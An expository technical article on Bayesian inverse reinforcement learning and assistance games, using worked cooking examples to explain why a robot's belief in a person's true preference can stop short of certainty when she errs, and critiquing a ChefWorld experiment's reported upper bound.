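# Why a robot's belief in a person's true preferences can stop short of certainty when the person acts suboptimally

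## How a robot infers what a person values from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number that scores what happens, and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. But people write bad rewards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and the plan that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

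A robot that watches people doesn't need a hand-written reward, but it has to guess what they want from what they do. ("Robot" in this literature means any AI system.) In the Bayesian versions of the method, the guess is a belief, which gives a probability for each thing the person might want. The probability of the right answer may not approach 1 even as the robot sees more, because people make mistakes, and a mistake can be exactly what someone with a different aim would have done on purpose.

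### A kitchen with two dishes

In a simple example, a person is making either soup or salad while a robot stands by to help. The robot does not know which dish she is making, and she cannot or will not tell it. Soup takes three tomatoes, salad takes three bunches of spinach, and she prepares one item per turn while the robot, for now, only watches. This example is smaller than ChefWorld, a similar simulated task that Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) built in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*.

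The state is the set of ingredients already prepared on the counter. An action is preparing a tomato or a bunch of spinach. The reward is 10 points for finishing the dish the person wants, minus 1 point for each turn she takes. The reward therefore depends on a parameter θ, the dish she wants, which is either soup or salad. Her true preference is the actual value of θ, written θ*, and the robot's belief in it is b(θ*).

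Her choice depends on the action value, Q, which is the total future reward she can expect if she takes an action now and acts well afterwards. Suppose she wants soup and the counter is empty. If she starts with a tomato, she finishes in three turns, so Q is 10 − 3 = 7. If she starts with spinach, she finishes in four, so Q is 6. For a cook who wants salad, the two values are swapped. The gap stays at 1 on every turn until the dish is done, because a wrong item always delays the dish by exactly one turn. Most papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, but this example is short enough not to need one. An action is suboptimal if some other action has a higher Q under the true preference, so spinach is suboptimal for a cook who wants soup.

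### From one reward to a belief over many

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they call degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. They use heuristics to choose one reward function, preferring those under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

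Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, declined to pick. There is too little information in the behaviour to single out one answer, they argue, so the learner should keep a probability for every candidate. It starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before it has seen anything. It also needs a likelihood, which says how probable each action would be if a given candidate were the true one. This second ingredient is the human model, and nearly everything that can go wrong later goes wrong there. Bayes' rule combines the two after each action a in state s:

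$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

The new belief in θ is the old belief times the likelihood, rescaled so that all the beliefs sum to 1.

This inference relies on two assumptions. The person is trying to maximise total reward (rather than, say, trying out ingredients at random to see what happens), and her way of choosing does not change over time. The second assumption lets the learner treat her actions as separate pieces of evidence and multiply their likelihoods. The method does not assume that she is infallible, which Ramachandran and Amir count among its advantages. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent that fell short of optimal play. One learned by trial and error but stopped before it had finished, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the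 Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This result is encouraging, but both agents came fairly close to optimal play, and the distance between the estimated and true rewards does not measure how much probability the learner assigns to the true reward.

### The Boltzmann model and one full update

The usual human model makes better actions more probable without making them certain. A Boltzmann-rational human picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ):

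$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

The formula is a special case of Luce's choice rule, a model of decisions from psychology and econometrics. Fisac and colleagues call β the rationality coefficient. The human ignores Q and chooses at random when β = 0, and she always takes the best action as β goes to infinity. For any β in between, her choice probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions. If a cook has two ingredients whose Q values differ by 1, she picks the right one with probability 0.622 at β = 0.5, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5.

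The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the human's behavior unchanged. Fisac and colleagues describe a human with β = 1 as highly irrational in their ChefWorld task, where only cooking the right recipe is rewarded. In a task with rewards in the hundreds, the same β would describe someone who rarely makes a mistake.

The model is old but still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a learner that chooses the situations in which it observes the expert.

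Now the update. The robot starts with an even prior, 0.5 on soup and 0.5 on salad, and its human model has β = 1. The cook wants soup and prepares a tomato. Under soup that action has probability e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁶) = 0.731, and under salad it has probability 0.269. Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\text{soup}) = \frac{0.731 \times 0.5}{0.731 \times 0.5 + 0.269 \times 0.5} = 0.731$$

Had she reached for the spinach, the two likelihoods would have changed places and the belief in soup would have dropped to 0.269.

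Chains of such updates are easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the belief in one preference divided by the belief in the other. Multiplication turns into addition:

$$\log \frac{b'(\text{soup})}{b'(\text{salad})} = \log \frac{b(\text{soup})}{b(\text{salad})} + \log \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{soup})}{P(a \mid s, \text{salad})}$$

With an even prior, the log-odds of soup start at 0. In this kitchen every tomato adds 1 and every bunch of spinach subtracts 1, so the robot's belief depends only on how many more tomatoes than bunches of spinach it has seen, over this meal and any later ones for which she wants soup again. Three tomatoes and one bunch of spinach, in any order, leave the log-odds at 2 and the belief in soup at 0.881. A lead of five tomatoes raises the belief to 0.993, and one mistaken bunch of spinach then lowers it only to 0.982, because the same change in log-odds changes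 the probability very little near certainty.

How far each action moves the robot's belief depends on the β in its model. At β = 5, each action shifts the log-odds by 5 instead of 1, so if the robot starts with an even belief, seeing the cook choose a tomato once moves it to 0.993, and seeing her slip once moves it to 0.007. A robot that assumes the cook is highly competent therefore learns quickly from her good choices but is misled just as strongly by her errors.

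The list of possible actions also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the Boltzmann model satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. This causes a problem when some options are near-copies of each other. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass on the left or the right, with one equally good path on each side, so the model assigns each side a probability of 0.5. If two more equally good paths are added on the right, the model assigns the left a probability of 0.25, even though the person hasn't changed.

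The same thing happens in the kitchen example. Suppose the robot's list has two entries for tomatoes, one for each of two identical bowls. Taking a tomato from either bowl now raises a belief of 0.5 that the person wants soup to 0.67 instead of 0.73, and taking spinach lowers it to 0.21 instead of 0.27. How far a slip moves the belief therefore depends partly on how the robot lists the options. *LESS is More* proposes a correction that accounts for how similar the options are, but the cooking experiments in this literature mostly keep the plain Boltzmann form.

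### Suboptimal is not the same as misleading

In the two-ingredient kitchen, a cook who wants soup but chooses spinach makes a bad move and also gives the robot bad evidence. The move is bad because it serves her values poorly, but whether it misleads the robot depends on the robot's model of how humans act. An action is misleading if that model makes it more probable under a wrong preference than under the true one, so that observing it shifts the log-odds toward the wrong preference.

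A suboptimal action can still move the robot's belief toward the truth. Suppose the shelf also holds a tin of tomatoes, which does the same job as a fresh tomato but takes a turn and a half. If the cook wants soup, Q is 7 for a fresh tomato, 6.5 for the tin and 6 for spinach. If she wants salad, Q is 7 for spinach, 6 for a fresh tomato and 5.5 for the tin, which would waste a turn and a half. She wants soup but opens the tin without thinking. With β = 1, the robot's model gives this action a probability of 0.31 if she wants soup and 0.14 if she wants salad, so the robot's belief in soup rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

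An optimal action can lower a robot's belief in what the person wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human and a robot who make either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot begins with the meat. A human who ignores the robot can start with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. She picks at random among the ingredients that are equally good for her. If she wants soup and starts with bread, her action is optimal, but it has probability 1/3 under soup and 1/2 under sandwich, so Bayes' rule lowers the robot's belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.4. Meat has the same effect. Only a tomato, which the sandwich doesn't use, makes the robot certain that she wants soup. When she wants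 soup, her first move therefore lowers the robot's belief in soup two times out of three, although the average belief after that move rises to 0.6.

A person's suboptimal action therefore does not by itself explain the robot's low belief in that person's true preferences. The explanation also depends on how the robot interpreted the action under its model.

### When the human knows the robot is learning

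So far the cook has acted as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the human's reward. Both start from the same prior over θ, but only the human knows its true value. The shared reward is meant to ensure that a robot that learns people want coffee in the morning fetches it for them rather than wanting coffee itself. Plain inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the human acts as though the robot did not exist.

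They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. In such a game, the robot can discard the history of the human's actions as long as it keeps its belief b, which contains everything useful it has learned about her. This is one reason to watch b(θ*) closely.

The game changes which actions count as mistakes. In an example from the same paper, the human makes two office supplies, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1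 from the robot's work. In the exact solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a demonstrator who ignores the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

In a kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, the optimal solution has a human who wants a sandwich begin by waiting. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she did. Whether an action is suboptimal therefore depends on which Q-function is used to judge it. Waiting is an error under the Q-function of a lone cook, but it is her best move under the Q-function of the game, which accounts for the robot's response. This works only if the robot expects her to choose actions that teach it what she wants.

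Researchers now often call these games assistance games. Earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in a version of Minecraft where an assistant helps a player build a house the assistant has never seen. The assistant still needs a human model at this scale, and the paper lists this need as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games, because an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real people.

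Hadfield-Menell and colleagues close with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". In log-odds, b(θ*) = 1 is infinitely far away, and with a finite β each action can move the belief only a finite distance, so the belief can converge only in the long run. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) says that the belief in the true preference should tend to 1 if the log-likelihood ratios in its favour add up without bound. But it also reports an upper bound on that belief in a simulated kitchen when the human chooses irrationally. Although a wrong choice subtracts as much from the sum as a right one adds, the cook in the two-dish kitchen at β = 1 makes nearly three right choices for every wrong one. This raises the question of whether b(θ*) must reach 1.

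## The ChefWorld experiment: a belief that stopped rising

The reported upper bound comes from a simulation that Li and colleagues at Wuhan University of Technology published in the AAAI-26 proceedings. They found it while questioning an assumption in earlier work on humans who teach robots. Fisac and colleagues had assumed that the human can compute the robot's belief, or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and choose her actions accordingly. Li and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they gave their simulated human a possibly wrong estimate of the robot's belief.

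### The kitchen and the simulated cook

Li and colleagues' version of ChefWorld has a set of recipes, a set of ingredient types and storage for at most five raw items. On each turn the robot chooses an ingredient, and the human sees that choice before making her own. The pair earn a reward of 1 if the chosen ingredients match the dish she wants, and Li and colleagues interpret the total reward as the number of dishes completed. The pair only select ingredients, whereas in the original task by Fisac and colleagues they also had to chop, purée or toast them.

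A program plays the human. She is Boltzmann-rational, but her action values depend on more than the state of the kitchen:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b_H, a_R, \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b_H, a_H, a_R; \theta^*)\big)$$

Here a_R is the robot's choice, a_H is hers, and b_H is her estimate of the robot's belief. An action can have a high Q because it adds a useful ingredient or because it corrects the belief she thinks the robot holds.

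She can't observe the robot's belief, so the algorithm tracks it for her with a particle filter. It keeps 100 guesses, or particles, each of which is a complete belief that the robot might hold. After every turn it does three things:

1. It updates each guess by Bayes' rule, as the robot would have done if it had held that belief and seen the same actions.
2. It weights each guess by how probable the robot's latest choice would be under it. If the robot fetches spinach, a guess in which it is nearly sure of soup loses weight.
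3. It draws a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses get copied and bad ones disappear.

The robot always takes the action with the highest expected value under its belief. The filter can therefore distinguish two guesses about that belief only on a turn when they predict different actions. If the robot would fetch a tomato at any belief in soup above 0.6, watching it fetch tomatoes doesn't reveal whether its belief is 0.7 or 0.95.

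The robot has the opposite problem. To apply Bayes' rule to the human's action it needs the probability of that action under each preference, and this probability depends on b_H, which the robot can't see. Li and colleagues put the robot's own belief in its place:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The justification given is that b_H and b will agree once the algorithm converges. Until then, the robot interprets the human's actions as if she knew exactly what it believed.

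The published update for b_H multiplies the probability of each candidate preference by a factor that, after a substitution, no longer depends on the preference. Taken literally, this update would never change b_H, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels any factor common to all the candidates. The code presumably computes the estimate from the particles instead.

### The result in 200 steps

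In the main experiment, β was 1, the discount factor was 0.9, and each run lasted 200 steps. Li and colleagues repeated every experiment 10 times and plotted the mean. They compared their method, PFHDP, with three others.

Two of these, ECIRL and ECIRL-R, use a planning method from Malik and colleagues that works with any human model in which choices depend on Q. Li and colleagues apply it to a human who never errs in ECIRL and to a noisy human in ECIRL-R. The third, oDec-AIRL, comes from *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) and is designed for teams whose members come and go. For example, a robot might position the parts of a table and call a person over only to help with the screws.

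| Method | The robot's assumption about the human | Rank by b(θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| PFHDP | Noisy, and guided by her estimate of the robot's belief | Highest |
| ECIRL-R | Noisy, with no estimate of the robot's belief | Second |
| oDec-AIRL | No explicit human model | Third |
| ECIRL | Never errs | Lowest |

Li and colleagues report that when the human makes irrational decisions, the robot's belief in her true preferences, b(θ*), has "a clear upper bound". This plateau appears in the average over 10 runs, within 200 steps. They explain that she may choose actions that do not maximise the value function, which mislead the robot about what she wants. They attribute the ranking of the methods to how well each one models her. ECIRL does worst because it does not allow for her mistakes, and PFHDP does best because it accounts for both the noise in her choices and her view of the robot.

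The ranking is harder to interpret because the simulated human was not the same in every condition. If a method uses a joint action value, which takes the robot's actions into account, the human chooses by that value too. Otherwise she chooses by her own value function, which leaves the robot out. Part of PFHDP's lead may therefore come from a human who behaves more helpfully, and the experiment can't show how large that part is.

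The other difficulty is that oDec-AIRL doesn't produce a belief over candidate preferences. Suresh and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish an expert team's recorded behaviour from the learner's, and they extract a single reward function from that network. The method has no list of candidate preferences. Li and colleagues still plot a belief in the true preference for oDec-AIRL, but they don't explain how they computed it.

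The rewards broadly match the beliefs. ECIRL earned little, and PFHDP earned the most in the two more complex kitchens (8 recipes with 5 ingredients, and 10 recipes with 6 ingredients).

Li and colleagues also tested the four methods in GridWorld, where the human and the robot move around a square grid. Certain feature points on the grid are worth +1 or −1 depending on the human's preferences, and the reward anywhere else depends on the distances to those points. They measured the average distance between the robot's candidate preferences and the true one, weighted by the robot's belief. ECIRL again did worst and PFHDP best, and the curves oscillated much more than in ChefWorld. A robot that puts all its belief on a preference close to the true one scores well on this measure, even though b(θ*) is zero. The GridWorld results therefore show that learning was harder there, but they don't show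 the plateau again.

### More rational humans, and a reversal

Li and colleagues then varied β in ChefWorld and extended the runs to 500 steps. The robot started with an even belief over the recipes, and the human started with a random estimate of that belief, so that the estimate would be wrong at first. The researchers tracked b(θ*) and the gap between b_H and b.

At β = 0.5, neither measure settled. The human acted nearly at random, so the robot learned little from her. The robot's mistaken updates made its own actions a poor guide to what it believed, and both beliefs kept oscillating. At the higher values of β, the human and the robot came to agree about the robot's belief. They agreed sooner when the human was more rational, at about step 260 for β = 1, step 140 for β = 5 and step 80 for β = 10.

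The human and the robot can agree about what the robot believes without that belief being true. She may know, for example, that the robot gives soup only a modest probability. Li and colleagues make this point, and their results support it, since b(θ*) ended at different levels for the three values of β even though b_H and b agreed in every case. Surprisingly, the belief in the true preference ended higher at β = 5 than at β = 10. They attribute this to highly rational humans being less adept at producing actions that teach, and infer that β has to stay within a certain range.

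This reason is hard to reconcile with their own human model. The human's Q already includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief. If teaching the robot is worth the effort, the teaching action has the highest Q, and a human with a higher β will choose it more often. Earlier results from Fisac and colleagues fit this. In their ChefWorld with four recipes, a teaching human and a robot that expected to be taught cooked the right dish 29% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 2.5, 97% at β = 5 and always when she was perfectly rational. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because Fisac and colleagues measured success rather than belief and their human knew the robot's belief, but their results don't suggest that rational humans teach badly.

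The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that suboptimal choices caused the plateau. A human with β = 10 makes fewer such choices than one with β = 5, so by that explanation b(θ*) should have ended higher at β = 10.

### What else could hold the belief down

The upper bound is an observation from a graph. Li and colleagues do not prove that one exists. Their condition for b(θ*) to tend to 1 is that, for every wrong preference θ,

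$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \log \frac{P(a_t \mid \theta^*)}{P(a_t \mid \theta)} \to \infty$$

If the list of candidates is finite and each starts with a nonzero probability, b(θ*) tends to 1 exactly when all these sums grow without limit. The condition therefore restates the conclusion in log-odds and doesn't specify which humans satisfy it. Li and colleagues argue informally that a human with too small a β won't satisfy it. But occasional misleading actions don't stop the sums from growing, as long as the informative ones outweigh them.

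An analysis of the published method suggests four other possible causes of the plateau: too few steps, averaging over runs, ingredients that several recipes share, and the robot's use of its own belief in place of b_H. Li and colleagues did not separate their effects, and more than one may have contributed.

The experiment may have been too short for the belief to reach certainty. At β = 1 the human and the robot took about 260 steps to agree, and the main experiment stopped at 200. (The 260 comes from runs in which the human's estimate started at random, so it may overstate the delay in the main experiment.) More importantly, each action may reveal very little. Suppose the two-dish kitchen gave a single reward of 1 on completion, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no penalty for each turn. A wrong item would then delay the reward by one turn, which reduces its discounted value by at most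 0.1. At β = 1 the cook would pick the right item only 52.5% of the time, and each choice would move the robot's log-odds by 0.1. Averaged over many runs, the robot's belief in the true dish would be about 0.68 after 200 steps and 0.81 after 500. On a graph, the curve would seem to flatten out well below 1, although the belief would eventually reach 1.

The result is sensitive to how the reward is defined. If the cook starts the same dish again each time she finishes it, a wrong item delays all the later dishes too. For a dish of three items, the reward lost to a slip rises to 0.3 or more and the average log-odds reach about 9 by step 200, which is more than enough for near certainty. Since Li and colleagues count completed dishes, their experiment may be closer to this case, though it has 8 or 10 recipes to tell apart instead of two.

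The plateau could be an effect of averaging. A mean of 0.8 over 10 runs could come from 10 robots that are each 80% sure, or from 8 that are nearly certain of the right dish and 2 that are nearly certain of a wrong one. The individual runs would plateau at 0.8 only in the first case. There is some reason to suspect the second. In a single run, a belief can stay flat below 1 only if the actions have stopped carrying information. If each action still moves the log-odds by 1, a belief of 0.8 goes to 0.92 or 0.60 on the next turn, and averaging over runs smooths out these jumps. In the slow version of the two-dish kitchen just described, the robot would still favour the wrong dish after 200 steps in about one run in five, and hardly any individual run would match the smooth average of 0.68. Plotting the 10 runs separately would show which case is correct.

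With 8 recipes and 5 ingredients, the recipes must overlap, so some of the human's best choices will fit several dishes equally well. Malik and colleagues found that this ambiguity caused failures in their own cooking task, where the human and robot failed to make the right dish up to half the time when the human acted as if she were alone. Overlap by itself only slows the robot's learning, as long as the recipes call for different choices at some point. But it may explain the reversal between β = 5 and β = 10 better than bad teaching does.

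Suppose soup and stew both call for an onion next, and the only other option is a carrot. The carrot is worth 1 less than the onion to the cook if she wants soup, and 2 less if she wants stew. She wants soup, the robot knows her β, and she faces this same choice 500 times. Each onion she picks is almost no evidence about which dish she wants. The robot learns more from how often she mistakenly picks the carrot, because a cook who wants soup loses less by this mistake and makes it more often. At β = 5 she will pick the carrot about three times in 500, and each carrot adds about 5 to the log-odds of soup, which more than offsets the slight evidence for stew from all the onions. At β = 10 she is more rational, and there is a 98% chance that she never picks the carrot. If she never does, the robot sees none of the informative mistakes, and its belief in soup goes from 0.5 to 0.49.

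Real recipes diverge at some point, so the effect in ChefWorld would be weaker than this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw something similar in a grid navigation task. They varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and the robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing. A robot that expected near-perfect behaviour could not tell apart the many preferences that lead to the same best path. Their experiment changed only the robot's expectation, while in ChefWorld the human's actual rationality changes with it, but the robot would fail to distinguish preferences in the same way.

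The robot's update substitutes b for b_H, which would be correct if the human knew what the robot believed. While the two differ, the robot's model of her is misspecified because it has the right β but the wrong Q-values. At β = 1, this could have been true throughout the main experiment.

Suppose a robot is undecided about whether a cook wants soup or a sandwich. It expects her to know this and to signal clearly, by taking a tomato 80% of the time if she wants soup and bread 80% of the time if she wants a sandwich. (The figures are invented.) The cook wants soup but thinks the robot has already worked this out. She needs both ingredients, so taking either one is not a mistake, and she takes each equally often. Each tomato adds 1.39 to the robot's log-odds of soup and each piece of bread subtracts 1.39, so on average the robot gets no closer to the truth while the misunderstanding lasts.

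*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), an economics paper, uses a standard theorem on martingales (processes whose expected next value equals their current one) to show that a learner's belief eventually settles if its model is right. It warns that this can fail when the model is misspecified. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits the economist Nyarko with first identifying beliefs that cycle without settling. In the setting it studies, beliefs cycle because they guide actions, and those actions determine what evidence arrives next. ChefWorld has this kind of feedback loop. The robot's belief determines which ingredient it fetches, the human revises b_H when she sees the ingredient, and her next action depends on b_H.

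The persistent oscillation at β = 0.5 could therefore result from the substitution as well as from her randomness. It is only weak evidence that the substitution matters, because even a robot with a perfect model would have an unsettled belief after 500 nearly random choices. But the simulation has access to both beliefs, so it would be easy to rerun it with b_H in the robot's update and see whether the plateau moves.

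## A robot that assumes the human never errs

The robot that did worst in ChefWorld had a human model that left no room for mistakes. Such a model is the Boltzmann model with β taken to infinity, and it gives every suboptimal action a probability of zero. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, derive the belief update that results when the human takes action a in state s:

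$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} \dfrac{b(\theta)}{|A^*(s,\theta)|} & \text{if } a \in A^*(s,\theta) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here A*(s, θ) is the set of best actions for someone who wants θ, and |A*(s, θ)| is the number of actions in it.

Suppose the cook wants soup but absent-mindedly starts with spinach. Spinach is never the best choice for soup, so b(soup) drops to 0. Each later update multiplies the old belief, so b(soup) stays at 0 no matter how many tomatoes the cook picks afterwards. In log-odds, the slip subtracts infinity. With any finite β, however large, the slip subtracts a finite amount, which later choices can offset. At β = 50, one bunch of spinach takes the log-odds of soup from 0 to −50, and two tomatoes then take them to +50.

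A robot that assumes the human never errs ignores the size of a mistake. A cook who wants soup loses only half a point by choosing the tin of tomatoes, and a robot with β = 1 counts that choice as evidence for soup. The robot that assumes perfection treats it as impossible for her, just like choosing the spinach.

If the cook errs independently on 5% of her actions, the probability that the robot has not eliminated θ* after n actions is 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.36 after 20 actions and 0.08 after 50. The average of b(θ*) over many runs can't exceed this probability, counting a run as 0 once the robot has eliminated θ*. The average may still rise at first. With 8 equally likely recipes, and each correct action ruling out half of those that remain, it rises from 0.125 to 0.86 in three actions. Each further action then lowers it by 5%. A more competent cook only slows the decline. At β = 5, the cook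 in the two-dish kitchen errs less than once in a hundred actions, yet the robot eliminates θ* within 100 actions in about half of all runs.

### When no candidate is left

Lazarski and Fisac prove their formula only for actions that are best under at least one candidate. If an action is best under none of the candidates that still have nonzero probability, all their probabilities drop to zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. In the two-dish kitchen this takes two actions. Spinach eliminates soup, and a tomato then eliminates salad.

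If the robot rules out every preference on its list, it can at least tell that its model of the human is wrong or that the list is incomplete. It can't tell this when the person's mistake happens to fit another dish. For example, if the person picks spinach by mistake, the robot becomes certain that they want salad and fetches more spinach.

Lazarski and Fisac leave out actions that are very unlikely under every goal, and remark that a robot observing one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. That is safe, but it isn't much help in a kitchen where one action in twenty is a slip. The robot could also discard the offending update and keep its old belief. (Li and colleagues blame a similar step, discarding the value estimate after a suboptimal action, for the poor result of their perfect-human baseline.)

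In the two-dish kitchen, discarding makes the first action decisive. If the cook starts with a tomato, the robot becomes certain of soup and discards every later choice of spinach as evidence. If she starts with spinach, it becomes certain of salad and discards every later choice of a tomato. A cook with β = 1 who wants soup starts with a tomato 73.1% of the time, so the robot's belief in soup, averaged over runs, plateaus at 0.731 after one action, even though the belief in each run is either 0 or 1. A robot with the right β would be nearly certain of soup after 50 actions in almost every run.

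The robot does no better if it goes back to the prior and then updates on the new action. Its belief jumps between 0 and 1 with the cook's latest choice, and again averages 0.731.

### Perfect and noisy humans in the cooperative solution

Li and colleagues later credited the method of Malik and colleagues with relaxing the assumption of perfect rationality, then used it as their baseline for a perfectly rational human. Both descriptions are correct because the paper by Malik and colleagues contains two versions of the calculation.

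The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. A plan σ for the robot specifies what it does now and how it will respond to each thing the human might do. Once the plan and the human's preference are fixed, each of her actions a has a definite value Q_H(s, a, σ), where s includes the dish she wants. The perfect-human version assumes that she takes the best action, so the value of the plan is

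$$V_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} Q_H(s, a, \sigma)$$

Malik and colleagues prove that this yields an optimal policy for the robot, provided that the human never errs. The noisy-human version replaces the maximum with an average over what she might do:

$$V_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid Q_H)\, Q_H(s, a, \sigma)$$

The robot has to know π_H, the rule that links the human's choices to Q. Whether it models the human as perfect or noisy, the robot no longer has to search through every strategy the human might follow. In a kitchen with three recipes and two ingredients, the perfect-human version cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The noisy-human version has the same computational complexity.

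In a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues then varied the simulated human and the robot's model of her separately. A teaching human takes the robot's response into account, and a solo human acts as if she were alone. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right recipe.

| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching, noise | Robot expects solo, no errors | Robot expects solo, noise |
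|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96.1% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 75.2% |
| Solo, no errors | 74.3% | 68.6% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Solo, noisy | 35.7% | 40.9% | 37.8% | 48.4% |

Assuming that a noisy human never errs lowers a robot's success rate by less than one percentage point if she teaches and the robot expects teaching, but by about ten points if she acts alone and the robot expects that. The assumption can help when the human teaches but the robot expects her to act alone. The robot then succeeds in at least 97% of games if it assumes no errors, but in only about 75% if it allows for noise. One possible reason is that a robot that allows for noise attributes part of a deliberate signal to chance.

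In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues tested ten human policies, including some that act at random 1% or 10% of the time and some biased toward waiting. Teaching again made the human-robot pair more robust to errors. In a pilot with 12 people, the robot that expected to be taught did clearly better than the one that didn't when there were five recipes to choose from, and about equally well when there were two, three or four.

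These results damage the assumption of perfection less than the arithmetic of elimination would suggest, but the games are short. In Malik and colleagues' running example, a sandwich or a soup takes two turns because both partners prepare an item on each turn. At a 5% error rate, the probability that θ* has not been eliminated after two human actions is 0.90. Malik and colleagues also measured finished recipes, not belief. Because recipes share ingredients, a robot can fetch the right item while believing that the person wants a different dish.

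### Tolerating a limited loss

A robot can assume a limit on how much reward a person loses through her errors, instead of modelling how she errs. An early example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), showed that watching suboptimal people as well as an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of reward functions that fit the behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use only suboptimal people.

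They describe each demonstrator k by her occupancy d_k, the share of discounted time she spends on each combination of state and action. They also need a declared tolerance ε_k, an upper limit on the reward she loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all combinations, which gives the tolerances a fixed scale. The loss of a behaviour d under a reward r is

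$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} r^\top d' - r^\top d$$

and the robot keeps every reward that puts every demonstrator within her tolerance:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_{k} \{\, r : \text{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \,\}$$

The result is a set of rewards rather than a belief, so each reward is either in the set or not, and nothing corresponds to b(θ*). With one demonstrator and ε = 0, the set contains exactly the rewards under which she never errs.

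Suppose the cook wants soup and picks spinach by mistake once in 20 actions. Her loss is 0.05 points per action, but it would be 0.95 if she wanted salad. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot still keeps soup as a possible preference despite the mistake, and it rules out salad.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of surviving rewards, because it only adds a constraint. The set shrinks exactly when some surviving reward gives the new demonstrator a loss above her tolerance. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators visited N combinations in all and the new one spends a share α of her time on others, the set shrinks whenever her tolerance is below α/N. A reward that has the same positive value on the N old combinations and is zero elsewhere fits all the earlier demonstrators perfectly but gives the new one a loss of α/N. With N = 100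 and α = 0.5, the condition is met if her tolerance is below 0.005.

The two recovery theorems concern d*, the occupancy of an optimal policy that the robot never observes. They limit the gap, which is the largest loss that d* suffers under any reward still in the set. The closeness theorem states that

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\epsilon) \in \text{conv}(\mathcal{D})} \{\, \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \,\}$$

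where conv(𝒟) contains all weighted averages of the demonstrators together with the same averages of their tolerances. The gap is small if some blend of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small average tolerance.

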